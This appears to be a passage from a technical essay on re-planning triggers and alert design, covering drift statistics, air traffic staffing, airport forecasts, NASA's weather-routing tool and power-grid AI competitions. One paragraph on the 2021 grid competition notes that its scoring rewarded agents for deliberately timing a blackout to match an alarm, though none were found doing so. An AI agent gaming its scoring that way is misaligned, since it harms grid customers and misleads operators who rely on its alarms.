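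Potgieter and colleagues also object that the rule almost never responds to the moderate change when there are 500 cases. This objection is less convincing, because a true PSI of 0.1 is well below 0.25. A large sample should therefore stay under the cut-off, and Lewis's own scheme would call for an investigation at most. The rule's real defect is inconsistency, since the same change in the population would trigger a new model more than half of the time in a small bank portfolio and almost never in a large one.

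Replacing the cut-off with an ordinary significance test creates the opposite problem. At the 5% level with ten bins, the limit for the PSI is 16.9 divided by the number of cases, which is 0.34 for 50 cases but 0.0017 for 10,000. A large organisation would get constant alerts about changes too small to matter.

Potgieter and colleagues therefore test whether the change exceeds a tolerance. Their statistic is

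PRS = Σ_j (q_j − p_j)² / p_j

where p_j is the reference share in bin j and q_j the recent share, as in the PSI. The user chooses a shift δ that is acceptable in any bin, and a larger one, Mδ, that is not. A low result means that the model can stay in use, an intermediate one calls for closer monitoring, and a high one calls for a new model. In the team's banking examples, the thresholds allow a 5% chance of demanding a new model when the shift is only δ, and a 10% chance of continuing as normal when it is Mδ. Separating these errors is a clear improvement, because an organisation can decide how much it fears each of them.

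Their recommended formula for δ undoes some of this by making the tolerance proportional to the standard error of a bin's share, so the tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. With 50 cases in five equal bins, δ is about 2 cases per bin, or 4 percentage points. With 10,000 cases in 20 bins, it is about 15 cases, or 0.15 percentage points. Yet a shift of a given size is no more harmful when the bank has more customers. Potgieter and colleagues present the formula as only one option, and their results allow a better one. They show that if each bin has its own probability of default, a shift of at most δ in every bin can change the portfolio's predicted default rate by no more than δ times the sum of those probabilities. With probabilities of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15%, a δ of 4 percentage points limits the change to 1.2 percentage points. A bank that knows how large an error in its predicted default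 rate it can tolerate could work backwards to a δ that doesn't depend on the number of customers.

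## Deciding when changed conditions call for a new plan

The supervisor needs to know whether her staffing plan still works, and the size of a change in the forecast is a poor guide to that. Suppose the forecast for a quiet morning hour rises from 15 entries to 24. With a standard error of 3, that rise would set off most monitors, but one controller team can still handle the traffic easily because the sector's capacity is 40. An afternoon rise from 34 to 37 is only a third as large, yet it may be a good reason to bring in a second team.

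### The chance of an overload

If forecast errors are roughly normal, the chance that traffic exceeds capacity is

P(overload) = 1 − Φ((c − f) / s)

where c is the capacity, f the forecast, s its standard error, and Φ(z) the share of a normal distribution below z. The table applies this to the supervisor's sector. The last column gives the average number of entries above capacity, counting an hour without an overload as zero.

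| Situation | Forecast | Capacity | Standard error | Chance of overload | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon forecast | 34 | 40 | 3 | 2% | 0.03 |
| Forecast rises | 37 | 40 | 3 | 16% | 0.25 |
| Storm cuts capacity | 34 | 34 | 3 | 50% | 1.2 |
| Storm makes the forecast less certain | 34 | 40 | 6 | 16% | 0.5 |
| Forecast at 13:30 | 41 | 40 | 2 | 69% | 1.4 |
| Quiet morning, after the rise | 24 | 40 | 3 | under 0.0001% | 0 |

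In two of these cases the plan gets much worse while the traffic forecast stays at 34. A monitor that tracks only the forecast would miss both. The assistant therefore has to recalculate the chance of an overload whenever the forecast, the capacity or the standard error changes.

The second and fourth rows have the same chance of an overload, but the average excess is twice as large in the fourth because larger forecast errors produce larger overloads when they occur. If 41 entries are a nuisance and 50 are dangerous, the average excess is a better measure than the chance of an overload.

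Capacity is also uncertain. If its standard error is 4 and its errors are independent of those in the traffic forecast, the gap between capacity and traffic has a standard error of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The noon margin of 6 entries is then 1.2 standard errors, and the chance of an overload is 12% instead of 2%. The errors probably aren't independent, because a storm that sends extra flights into a sector can also reduce that sector's capacity. If the traffic and capacity errors have a correlation of −0.5, the chance of an overload rises to 16%.

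The smallest percentages are the least reliable. Entries are whole numbers, so 40.5 is arguably a better limit than 40, and using it lowers the noon figure from 2.3% to 1.5%. Large forecast errors may also be more common than under a normal distribution. Engineers can check the formula by counting how often past traffic exceeded the forecast by 6 or more.

### Whether a new plan is worth its cost

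Let L be the loss from an overload and K the full cost of changing the plan, including the extra staff. Let p₀ be the chance of an overload under the present plan and p₁ the chance under the new one. Changing the plan is worthwhile if

(p₀ − p₁) · L > K

If the second team removes nearly all the risk, p₁ is close to zero and the rule becomes p₀ > K/L. An organisation that considers an overload ten times as bad as a change of plan should split the sector once the chance of an overload passes 10%. If the new plan left a 2% risk, the threshold would be 12%.

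The supervisor sees a forecast, not a probability, so it helps to convert the probability limit into a number of entries. With a capacity of 40, she should split the sector when the forecast exceeds the following values.

| L/K | Limit on the chance of overload | Standard error 2 | Standard error 3 | Standard error 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 38.3 | 37.5 | 35.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 37.4 | 36.2 | 32.3 |
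| 20 | 5% | 36.7 | 35.1 | 30.1 |
| 50 | 2% | 35.9 | 33.8 | 27.7 |

With a standard error of 3, raising the cost ratio from 5 to 20 lowers the limit by 2.4 entries. At a ratio of 10, doubling the standard error to 6 lowers it by 3.8. Estimating the costs roughly may therefore cause less error than using a standard error from calmer afternoons. The ratio still matters, because at 50 the noon forecast of 34 would already have justified a second team.

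This calculation helps only if the model is sound, so it depends on good monitoring of forecast errors. If the airlines' new habit has raised the true average to 43 while the forecast stays at 34, the rule uses a 2% chance of an overload when the real chance is 84%, and the supervisor leaves the sector with one team.

### The last useful moment

A new plan takes time to put in place. If checking the forecast, briefing a second team and handing over half of the sector take 45 minutes, the supervisor has to decide by 14:15 to be ready at 15:00. But the spare team goes home at 13:00, so she has to decide by then.

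After 13:00 she can still ask flow managers to hold flights that haven't taken off or reroute aircraft already in the air, but these measures cost more than the second team. If they cost twice as much, they are justified only when the chance of an overload exceeds 20%, compared with 10% for the second team. At 13:30 the forecast is 41 and the chance is 69%, so they are justified. A forecast of 38 would give a chance of 16%, enough to have justified the second team but not these measures.

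Waiting has some value because later forecasts are more accurate. With the standard errors used earlier, 3 at noon and 2 at 13:30, a noon forecast of 34 would rise past the limit of 37.4 by 13:30 on about 6% of afternoons. Roughly 60% of overloads would occur on those afternoons, and the supervisor could prevent them if the spare team stayed until 13:30. If an overload is ten times as costly as a split, having that option would be worth about 8% of the cost of a split. Keeping the team for an extra half-hour may well cost more than that, so sending it home could be the right decision even though it turns out badly this afternoon.

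Reviews should be scheduled around decision deadlines as well as at regular intervals. If a team is due to leave at 13:00, an assistant that updates its forecast at noon and 13:00 gives the team no time to act on the second update before leaving. An update at 12:45 would use slightly older data but leave time to change the plan.

### Periodic and event-driven re-planning

Research on factory scheduling distinguishes periodic re-planning, which happens at fixed intervals, from event-driven re-planning, which happens after a disruption such as a machine breakdown. Hybrid policies combine the two.

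With periodic reviews every T hours, a change waits T/2 hours on average for the next review. Let R be the cost of a review, λ the number of important changes per hour, and D the cost of each hour that a change goes unaddressed. The cost per hour is

R/T + λ · D · T/2

and it is lowest at

T = √(2R / (λD))

If an important change comes once every ten hours and an hour's delay is as bad as five extra reviews, the best interval between reviews is two hours. If storms bring one such change every hour, the best interval is 38 minutes. Ten times as many changes shorten the interval only by a factor of about three, because extra reviews have drawbacks too.

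Event-driven re-planning appears to impose a much smaller burden than periodic reviews, as long as the monitor works. The table compares the two at the same rate of change, expressing the hourly burden as an equivalent number of reviews. It assumes that the monitor detects each change within 15 minutes and raises one false alarm every ten hours, but in the third row the monitor misses one change in five, and each missed change goes unnoticed for eight hours.

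| Policy | Reviews | Delay after detected changes | Missed changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic, every 2 hours | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Event-driven, nothing missed | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Event-driven, one in five missed | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| The same monitor, plus a review every 4 hours | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

These numbers are invented, but the danger is real. A frozen weather feed produces no events, so a purely event-driven assistant would keep the same plan for as long as the fault lasted. An occasional scheduled review limits the damage, provided it includes a check of how old the inputs are.

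Control engineers have a similar idea called event-triggered control. A controller keeps its last command until the measured state x has moved too far from the state x_last that it used to compute that command:

‖x − x_last‖ > threshold

The engineers usually derive the threshold from the requirement that the old command still keep the system stable. The threshold therefore tests whether the old decision still works, much as the overload calculation does. They also have to show that some minimum time always passes between triggers, since a badly designed rule could cause infinitely many updates in a finite time.

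### The cost of changing plans too often

Even a few plan updates an hour may be too many for a control room. With each new staffing plan, somebody calls in or releases a team, controllers hand over traffic, and neighbouring sectors learn whom to call. *Improving Manufacturing System Performance through Rescheduling* (Herrmann, 2001) lists disruption to existing plans as a drawback of rescheduling, along with the effort of computing a new schedule. Factory schedulers call this disruption "nervousness". Frequent reversals can also reduce trust, because staff have little reason to prepare for a plan they expect to change again.

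A single limit makes nervousness, or frequent changes of plan, likely, just as it makes an alert switch on and off repeatedly. With a limit of 36.2 entries, successive forecasts of 36, 37, 36 and 37 would change the plan three times.

The decision depends on both the cost of running the second team, S, and the disruption of each switch, W. If the sector has one team, a split is worthwhile when pL > S + W. If it has two, recombining them is worthwhile only when pL < S − W, since the saving on staff must exceed the expected loss from an overload plus the disruption of another switch. Suppose L is 100, S is 7 and W is 3. The supervisor should then split the sector when the chance of an overload passes 10%, but recombine it only when the chance falls below 4%. With a standard error of 3, these limits correspond to forecasts of 36.2 and 34.7. The limits differ because each switch is disruptive,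 so between them she should leave the sector as it is, whichever plan is in force.

Cruder rules can also keep a plan stable. One is a minimum gap between revisions, say 30 minutes, which limits the number of changes but also delays urgent ones unless the supervisor can override it. Another is a frozen period, during which the plan can't change. For example, the assistant might revise staffing only for times more than 30 minutes ahead, so controllers who are about to take over a sector can rely on their instructions. The frozen period shouldn't be much longer than people need to prepare. If it lasted two hours, a forecast issued after 13:00 couldn't change the staffing at 15:00.

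The assistant can also repair a plan instead of replacing it. A repair might split one sector, while a replacement might redraw the whole centre's sectors for the afternoon. Replacement generally finds a better plan on paper because it has more possibilities to choose from. To make the comparison fair, the assistant can minimise

expected loss + w · (number of assignments changed)

where w is the cost of changing one person's assignment. If a replacement reduces the expected loss by 12 and changes 15 assignments, and a repair reduces it by 9 and changes 2, the repair is better whenever w exceeds 3/13, or about 0.23. With w at zero, the assistant would reshuffle the entire centre for the slightest gain.

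Too much stability is also harmful, particularly as people already tend to keep to a plan once they have started on it.

### Amending an airport forecast

Aviation has long had detailed international criteria for when to amend a forecast. An airport forecast, or TAF, covers wind, visibility, weather and cloud at one airport. Forecasters follow a mixed policy, issuing TAFs at regular times and amending them in between.

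The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, used to publish the amendment criteria in Annex 3 to its founding convention. It has since moved them to a separate document on meteorology, *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2025), which became applicable on 27 November 2025. A new edition of Annex 3 took effect the same day, according to the World Meteorological Organization's notice *ICAO publishes new editions of Annex 3 and PANS-MET* (2025). The move makes the criteria easier to update but weakens their status. ICAO recommends its procedures to member states, and they apply in practice only where a state has enforced them. States must notify ICAO when they depart from its standards, but they don't have to do so for its procedures.

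The mandatory criteria in the document are freezing fog, freezing precipitation, moderate or heavy precipitation, thunderstorms, duststorms and sandstorms. The other criteria are recommendations.

| Element | When to amend the forecast |
|---|---|
| Wind direction | A change of 60° or more, if the mean speed is at least 10 knots before or after |
| Wind speed | A change of 10 knots or more in the mean |
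| Gusts | A change of 10 knots or more in how far gusts exceed the mean, if the mean is at least 15 knots before or after |
| Visibility | A change through 150, 350, 600, 800, 1,500 or 3,000 m, and through 5,000 m where many pilots fly by sight |
| Base of broken or overcast cloud | A change through 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 feet, and through 1,500 feet where many pilots fly by sight |
| Freezing fog, thunderstorms and the other mandatory phenomena | One begins, ends or changes in intensity |

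The wind-speed criterion measures change, while the visibility criterion comes closer to testing whether plans are still valid. A fall in expected visibility from 9,000 m to 5,500 m crosses none of the limits, so the forecast needs no amendment. A much smaller fall, from 900 m to 700 m, does need one because it crosses the 800 m limit. Fixed limits can also produce odd results, since a fall from 1,490 m to 810 m requires no amendment but one from 810 m to 790 m does.

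A 10-knot wind change may be irrelevant at one airport and force a change of runway at another. ICAO therefore adds a criterion for wind changes that pass through locally important values. The weather service sets these values with the air traffic authority and the airlines, taking into account which changes would require a different runway or exceed the main crosswind and tailwind limits of the aircraft that typically use the airport. This is the most useful part of the scheme for designers of other planning assistants, because the people who make the plans help define which changes would make a plan unworkable.

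The format also reduces nervousness. A forecaster who expects visibility to dip below 800 m now and then can mark the dips as TEMPO in the original forecast, if each is expected to last less than an hour and together they cover less than half of the forecast period. Users can then prepare for the dips, and the forecaster doesn't have to amend the forecast every time one begins or ends.

ICAO advises forecasters to leave changes with a probability below 30% out of a TAF and to present those with a probability of 50% or more as expected. Since forecasters give probabilities in tens of percent, a TAF can only state 30% or 40%. This keeps the forecast short, but a supervisor who should act on a 10% chance of an overload might care a great deal about a 20% chance of a thunderstorm, which the TAF won't show. An assistant that takes its weather from TAFs could treat that chance as zero.

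### Dynamic Weather Routes

NASA's Dynamic Weather Routes (DWR) tool tested plans more directly. Airline dispatchers filed routes around storms before take-off, often with large buffers in case the weather changed. Route Fifty's *NASA tech could trim air travel delays* (2016) quotes a NASA engineer as saying the buffers covered uncertainty in forecasts up to four hours ahead. The article contrasts DWR with a traditional method that relied on a teleconference every two hours. With that schedule, the next call would come an average of one hour after a change in the weather.

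McNally, Gong and Sahlman, in *Integration of Dynamic Weather Routes Automation with Air/Ground Data Communications*, describe how the tool worked:

1. It looked for airborne flights whose planned routes contained a large bend, which often meant that the flight was avoiding a storm.
2. It tried a direct route to a later point on the flight plan and calculated the flying time with current winds.
3. It checked the new route against forecast storms and other traffic, and added up to two extra waypoints if necessary.
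4. If the route saved at least five minutes, the default limit, the tool posted an alert with the sound of an old-fashioned cash register.

The tool searched for a better route every 12 seconds. It didn't check whether the weather had changed since the dispatcher filed the plan, so a large change in the weather that offered no shortcut produced no alert. The new route replaced part of the flight plan and left the rest unchanged.

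Updates ran every 12 seconds, as new aircraft positions arrived, but storm forecasts arrived every five minutes and wind data every hour. Most updates therefore calculated the flying time with the same wind data as the previous one.

American Airlines began testing DWR at its operations centre in Fort Worth, Texas, in July 2012. *Operational Evaluation of Dynamic Weather Routes at American Airlines* (McNally, Sheth and colleagues, 2013) reports that in the first three months, from 31 July to 31 October, the tool found savings of at least five minutes for 637 flights. Because of a staff shortage, the airline evaluated only 156 of these and accepted 71. The accepted routes offered 470 minutes of potential savings, while those nobody evaluated offered 4,066.

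After a route was accepted, an air traffic coordinator checked it, printed a picture of it and carried it by hand to the dispatcher in charge of the flight. If the dispatcher agreed, they sent a message to the pilots, who could then ask a controller for permission. The airline had also agreed not to request some changes, such as routes that would enter an over-capacity sector within 30 minutes. Staff had separate buttons for rejecting a route altogether and for cancelling one that might become acceptable later. Other planning assistants could usefully copy this distinction.

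From January 2013 to September 2014, 526 flights saved 3,290 minutes, an average of just over six minutes each, and 48 of them saved at least 15 minutes. At the researchers' assumed cost of $75 a minute, these savings were worth about $140,000 a year to one airline in one centre's airspace. But the tool had identified 62,899 minutes of possible savings, so only about 5% were achieved. Staff evaluated 22% of the proposals and accepted 62% of those. Of the savings accepted and sent to pilots, 37% appeared in actual route changes.

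With these losses, if 62% of proposals pass the airline and 37% of the savings then materialise, a five-minute proposal is worth little more than one minute, or about $86, on average. A coordinator, a dispatcher, the pilots and a controller all have to spend time on it to get that saving. Staff could evaluate fewer than a quarter of the proposals anyway, so with a higher limit they might have spent their time on the more valuable ones. The right limit depends on how often people carry out the new plan, and designers can't know this before a trial.

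The tool also allowed too little time for delay, assuming by default that an aircraft could start its new route five minutes after the calculation. The researchers examined 70 flights from 2014 for which dispatchers had accepted routes predicted to save at least ten minutes. Of these, 44 received a route change that saved more than a minute, on average 11.9 minutes after the dispatcher accepted. An airliner at 450 knots covers about 50 nautical miles in the extra seven minutes, so the original turning point was often well behind it. Controllers cleared one flight onto more direct routes 13 and 24 minutes after acceptance, and it saved 4.8 minutes, about half of what the dispatcher had proposed.

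Among these 70 flights, direct routes achieved 57% of the proposed savings, compared with 42% for routes with extra waypoints. Pilots had to type in the extra waypoints, and controllers may have preferred to issue direct routes. In *Improving Operational Acceptability of Dynamic Weather Routes*, NASA researchers Evans, Sridhar and McNally later tried to improve the proposals by analysing the routes that flights commonly used.

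McNally, Gong and Sahlman estimate that digital messages between pilots and controllers could have raised the savings to 14,429 minutes. The estimate assumes that every proposal would have reached the pilots' screens, and that the ones nobody evaluated were as good as the rest. The second assumption is doubtful if busy staff evaluated the most promising proposals first.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from storms. Borchers (2014) studied 752 flights with accepted proposals in 2013 and found that most of the potential savings came from direct routes in clear weather. These shortcuts may be worth taking, but they often have nothing to do with an outdated storm forecast. McNally's (2013) slides, *Dynamic Weather Routes*, report that on days with major storms, American's flights saved 10% more when staff were using the tool than when they weren't. Nobody assigned the days at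 random, so differences in the weather or in staff workload could explain some of that gap. A later trial report with the same main title reports that American's flights saved about 20% more than other airlines' flights, but that comparison has similar weaknesses.

Airlines now use commercial tools for the same purpose. In *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026), managers at Alaska Airlines describe Flyways, a system from the supplier of the FAA's SMART tool that suggests routes for dispatchers to adopt or ignore. The airline credits it with saving tens of thousands of flying hours and about a million gallons of fuel a year. These figures are hard to reconcile, because even 10,000 hours would put the saving at only 100 gallons an hour, and an airliner burns several hundred. The managers don't say how much a route must save before Flyways suggests it.

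### Dynamic sectors and railways

European researchers have built tools for almost the same decision the supervisor faces. The supervisor uses one of them to plan sectors and staff on the day. It groups and splits sectors as demand changes, taking into account flight data, staff availability and unplanned events such as bad weather. In validation tests, the tool raised peak capacity by 10% and cut the number of delayed flights by 5%, according to *More efficient airspace management*, a page from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU's air traffic research partnership. More than 30 countries have put it into use.

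A newer version also lets supervisors move sector boundaries. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ09-W2.02 Contextual Note* (2023) places this work between six hours and 15 minutes before the traffic arrives, though each centre can adjust these limits. The later limit works like the start of a frozen period. In one simulation, the system used a measure of traffic complexity to detect an imbalance between demand and capacity, and could then call an algorithm to calculate new sectors. This is event-driven re-planning. Complexity is probably a better trigger than a simple count of aircraft, since 34 aircraft avoiding a storm are harder to control than 34 on their usual routes. However, the note gives no numerical threshold for the imbalance. It reports that workloads were better balanced with the new tools, and that the number of separation infringements was similar with and without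 them.

Better weather data could make any of these triggers fire earlier. In a 2025 trial at the Reims control centre in France, flow managers used live weather tools from the company SITA on 21 days when weather reduced capacity. Air Cargo Week's *DSNA and SITA complete proof-of-concept airline-grade weather intelligence for ATC* reports that delays fell by up to 65%, saving an estimated 60,000 to 105,000 minutes. The estimate comes from the organisations that ran the trial, and its wide range suggests that nobody knows precisely what the delays would have been without the tools.

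For railways, Mussi and colleagues describe an assistant that recommends options to the dispatcher when trains deviate from the timetable, but they don't specify how large the deviation must be. A predicted conflict between trains, which the assistant can calculate from the timetable and current positions, would be a better trigger than a fixed limit in minutes. Suppose two trains use the same junction four minutes apart and need at least two minutes between them. A one-minute delay to the first train is harmless, but a three-minute delay forces the dispatcher to hold the second train or send it through first. On an otherwise empty branch line, a ten-minute delay might affect only the train's passengers.

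The possible responses also differ in how much disruption they cause. Mussi and colleagues list changes to a train's speed, place in the order, route and platform. Passengers may never notice if the second train slows slightly before the junction. Changing its platform requires them to move, and they can miss the train if the change is announced late. One change can also force others further along the line, so the assistant has to check how each change would affect the following trains before recommending it.

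## Designing the alert for the operator

By 13:30 the assistant has enough information to judge the supervisor's staffing plan. If her screen shows only "drift detected", she has to find the affected forecast, work out whether the change matters and think of a remedy, all while the time to act runs out. A better alert would look something like this:

> One controller team may not be enough from 15:00 to 16:00. The chance of overload is 69%, up from 2% at noon. Expected entries are 41 (probably 37 to 45), up from 34 at noon, and capacity is 40. The forecast changed because weather data since 13:15 have put the storm about 30 km from the sector at 15:00, instead of the 150 km assumed at noon. The latest weather data are from 13:25. The options are to hold departing flights on the ground, if requested by 14:15, or to reroute flights in the air, if requested by 14:40. The spare controller team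 left at 13:00.

The alert starts with the plan because the supervisor is responsible for staffing and has little use for a drift statistic. It gives the time of the change so that she can recheck any decision she based on the noon figure after 13:15. It also gives the time of the latest weather data so that she can spot a frozen feed. If the latest data were from 11:50, she would have reason to doubt the whole message.

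To find the cause, the assistant can rerun the model with one input at a time set back to its noon value. If restoring the noon weather lowers the forecast from 41 to 35, and restoring the noon schedules lowers it only to 40, the weather accounts for six of the seven extra entries. The contributions don't always add up to the total change, because inputs can reinforce each other, but a ranking is enough for an alert. The ranking reflects the model's calculation, so if the model is unsound, the stated cause may be wrong.

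The range from 37 to 45 extends two standard errors either side of the forecast. It covers only ordinary errors, so in an unusually violent storm the alert should add that the model's data include few similar cases. A single "confidence: 85%" would probably be worse than no figure, because the supervisor couldn't tell whether it meant the chance of an overload, the accuracy of the forecast or the chance that the alert was correct.

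Each option needs its own deadline because some actions take longer than others. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, note that grid operators can switch a line quickly, while starting up generation can take a few hours. They also describe control rooms with dozens of screens that give operators a great deal of information but little guidance on what to do. They want an assistant to rank the operator's tasks and show only the information relevant to those tasks. The supervisor's main display could show the first two lines of the alert and the options, with the rest one click away.

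Operators may also need a warning about the recommended action itself. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, the GridOptions tool can alert grid operators when it recommends a remedial action that it has not recommended before. Such an action deserves a closer check, though it may be a good one.

### Who should receive the alert

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight of AI into three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct or override single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects a report on one patient. In the systemic layer, developers look at many cases together and retrain or redesign the system when its model drifts. In the third layer, compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. The framework is a proposal from a 2025 research seminar, not an experimental result, but it fits well with the distinction between changed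 conditions and an unsound model.

Applied to the supervisor's centre, it might give the following messages.

| Finding | Message to the supervisor | Message to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| New weather data raise the forecast | The full alert, with options and deadlines | A log entry |
| The weather feed has stopped | Forecasts use weather data from 11:50, so check the storm's position by other means | A request for immediate repair |
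| Forecasts are too low on stormy afternoons | Add about 9 entries to today's forecast | Past errors, the date they began to grow, and the affected sectors |
| Inputs have drifted but errors are normal | None | A note for the next model review |

The third row is the easiest to get wrong. The supervisor needs a rough correction until the engineers have retrained the model, but she doesn't need the diagnosis. When the assistant can't tell changed conditions from a model fault, it should warn both the supervisor and the engineers, who can find the cause afterwards.

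Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm that they have no power to prevent. An alert at 14:50 would put the supervisor in that position because both of her options would have expired. The system should still send it so that controllers can prepare for a difficult hour, but the engineers should count the late alert as a failure of the alerting system, even though its forecast was right.

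### Learning to run a power network with trust

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that scored AI agents partly on their warnings. The idea was that an agent that sometimes fails can still be a useful assistant if the operator knows when to take over. The competition ran in summer and autumn 2021 and attracted 100 participants.

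Each agent ran a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks, in five-minute steps. A simulated opponent disconnected one line about once a day, for between two and eight hours. Any line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically, which could overload others. The agent could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions and could also change the output of power stations. If any customers lost power, the week ended in failure.

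At any step, the agent could send an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid. The organisers represented the operator's attention as a budget instead of involving a human operator. Each alarm used one point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent could therefore send three alarms in quick succession, but in the long run only about one every 16 hours.

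An alarm counted if it came between 60 and 10 minutes before a blackout. Any later and the operator would have no time to study the problem; any earlier and the warning would be too vague. The ideal was 35 minutes. For an alarm m minutes before the blackout, the published formula is

score = 100 · (1 − |35 − m| / 25) · F

where F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it didn't. If several alarms counted, the best one set the score. A week without a blackout earned 100, and a blackout without a valid alarm earned −200. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of operating the grid determined the other 70%.

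By this formula, an alarm 45 minutes ahead should score 60 points if it names the right area and 40 if it names the wrong one, but the results list 56 for two such alarms. All nine scores that Marot and colleagues list for valid alarms fit a version of the formula in which the fraction is squared. Under that version, only one of the nine alarms named the right area, while random guessing among three areas would have been right about three times. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with their conclusion that the agents were poor at locating failures.

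The two best agents, Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, compared as follows.

| | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |
| Total score | 57.5 | 47.6 |

Xd_silly searched for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if none of them relieved the overload. SupremaciaChina reacted faster to overloads and depleted its alarm budget. In one January week, it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before its blackout, which was too early to count, and had too little budget left to send another. Xd_silly got through the same crisis, kept some of its budget, and sent a valid alarm before a blackout four days later.

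Even the winner raised many alarms that were not followed by a blackout. It sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over all the weeks, and valid ones preceded only five blackouts. The scoring penalised the others only through the budget. Some of them may have been reasonable, since the grid could have been in real danger before the agent found a solution.

The scoring also gave agents an incentive to fail deliberately, because a blackout with a perfect alarm earned the same alarm score as no blackout. An agent that had already sent an alarm could gain by timing a blackout to match it. Marot and colleagues looked for this behaviour in the blackouts and found none.

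### Why simple alarm rules did well

Marot and colleagues also tested two simple alarm rules, each with two kinds of agent, on 24 month-long scenarios. One agent did nothing, and the other was an expert system that simulated many possible actions and chose among them. Neither kept the grid running to the end of any scenario, so each agent produced 24 failures for the alarm rules to predict.

The basic rule raised an alarm whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave successful alarms in 14 scenarios for the passive agent and 10 for the expert one. The improved rule also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack. It raised an alarm if a loss would cause a serious overload and there had been no recent alarm. This rule gave successful alarms in 21 scenarios for the passive agent but only 13 for the expert one.

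The rule worked well for the passive agent because its failures were easy to predict. With one line out, another overloaded and no response, a blackout was almost certain. The expert agent could often fix the same overload, so the alarm was often unnecessary and used up budget needed later. The expert agent's remaining failures had more complicated causes, which the rule didn't cover. Marot and colleagues conclude that rules are not enough and that agents should learn when to raise alarms. That seems plausible, but the winning entry relied mainly on a rule applied after a good search for remedies, so better planning may help as much as a learned alarm.

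The same problem would arise in the supervisor's centre. A rule that warns her whenever the forecast exceeds 40 is accurate if nobody responds to rising traffic. But if flow managers already hold flights when they see a storm coming, many of those warnings will be needless. The assistant should therefore include their usual response in the forecast it uses to trigger warnings.

### Later editions of the competition

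According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the competition's history, the 2022 edition shifted the emphasis to renewable energy. The 2023 edition scored warnings again, but agents now had to send an alert if they predicted that they couldn't cope with the loss of a particular line within the next hour, rather than predict when they would fail.

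This removes a basic unfairness from 2021, when some blackouts came so soon after the opponent's attack that no agent could have given ten minutes' notice without predicting a random event. An agent can judge its own ability to handle a line failure without knowing whether the failure will happen. The supervisor could use such alerts too. At 12:30, before anyone knows the storm's path and while the spare team is still in the building, the assistant could warn her that one team won't be enough if the storm turns towards the sector.

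The reward function in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward*, which agents could use in training, scores alerts once for each attack on a line. It has no attention budget and penalizes needless alerts directly.

| | Blackout within an hour of the attack | No blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Alert beforehand | +2 | −1 |
| No alert | −10 | +1 |

Let p be the chance of a blackout if the opponent attacks the line. An alert then earns 2p − (1 − p) on average, and silence earns −10p + (1 − p). The alert is better when

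3p − 1 > 1 − 11p, or p > 1/7

Because the rule from the section on thresholds counts a missed blackout six times as heavily as a needless alert, an agent should send an alert even if it expects to cope six times out of seven. A grid company with busier operators could raise the penalty for needless alerts and see how the agents' behaviour changes.

An example agent from RTE (2023) simulates the loss of each line open to attack and sends alerts for the worst cases, much like the improved rule of 2021. More ambitious entries ran the grid better, but their alerts were still far from perfect. In *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), Artelys, which develops software for grid operators, reports that its own agent came first with 64.96 points, ahead of an entrant with 64.11. The survey, however, puts Artelys second.

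Whatever the final order, alerts made a difference to the total scores. The scores are consistent with weights of 60% for grid operation, 15% for renewable energy use and 25% for alerts. Artelys scored slightly lower than its closest rival on operation and 13 points lower on renewables. Its 12-point lead on alerts, 61 to 49, was worth three points with these weights, enough to put it ahead.

### How people respond to false alarms and misses

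No people took part in these competitions, and a fixed budget is a crude model of how people respond to alarms. Psychologists distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (assuming all is well when it is silent). False alarms mainly weaken compliance, and misses weaken reliance.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, saw both effects in an experiment with simulated drones. Participants flew a mission, searched the ground and watched for system faults at the same time. One group had no automated fault-detection aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60% of the time. The group whose aid tended to miss faults looked away from the ground search to check the system themselves. The group whose aid tended to give false alarms kept looking at the ground but responded more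 slowly to alerts.

The most cited figure in this field is a reliability of 70%, below which a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon found that an aid was more likely to do harm than good. According to Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) in *Separation Management*, the review covered 16 studies and 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

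Rein and colleagues, writing for the FAA, repeated the analysis with stricter methods. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect, not just its significance. Their line crossed zero at 65%, with a confidence interval from 39% to 72%. All nine harmful effects came from two studies by the same research group, and without those studies the crossing point can't be calculated. The 70% figure is therefore a rough summary of a few experiments, and designers shouldn't treat it as a pass mark.

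Reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid judges correctly:

(hits + correct silences) / (all cases)

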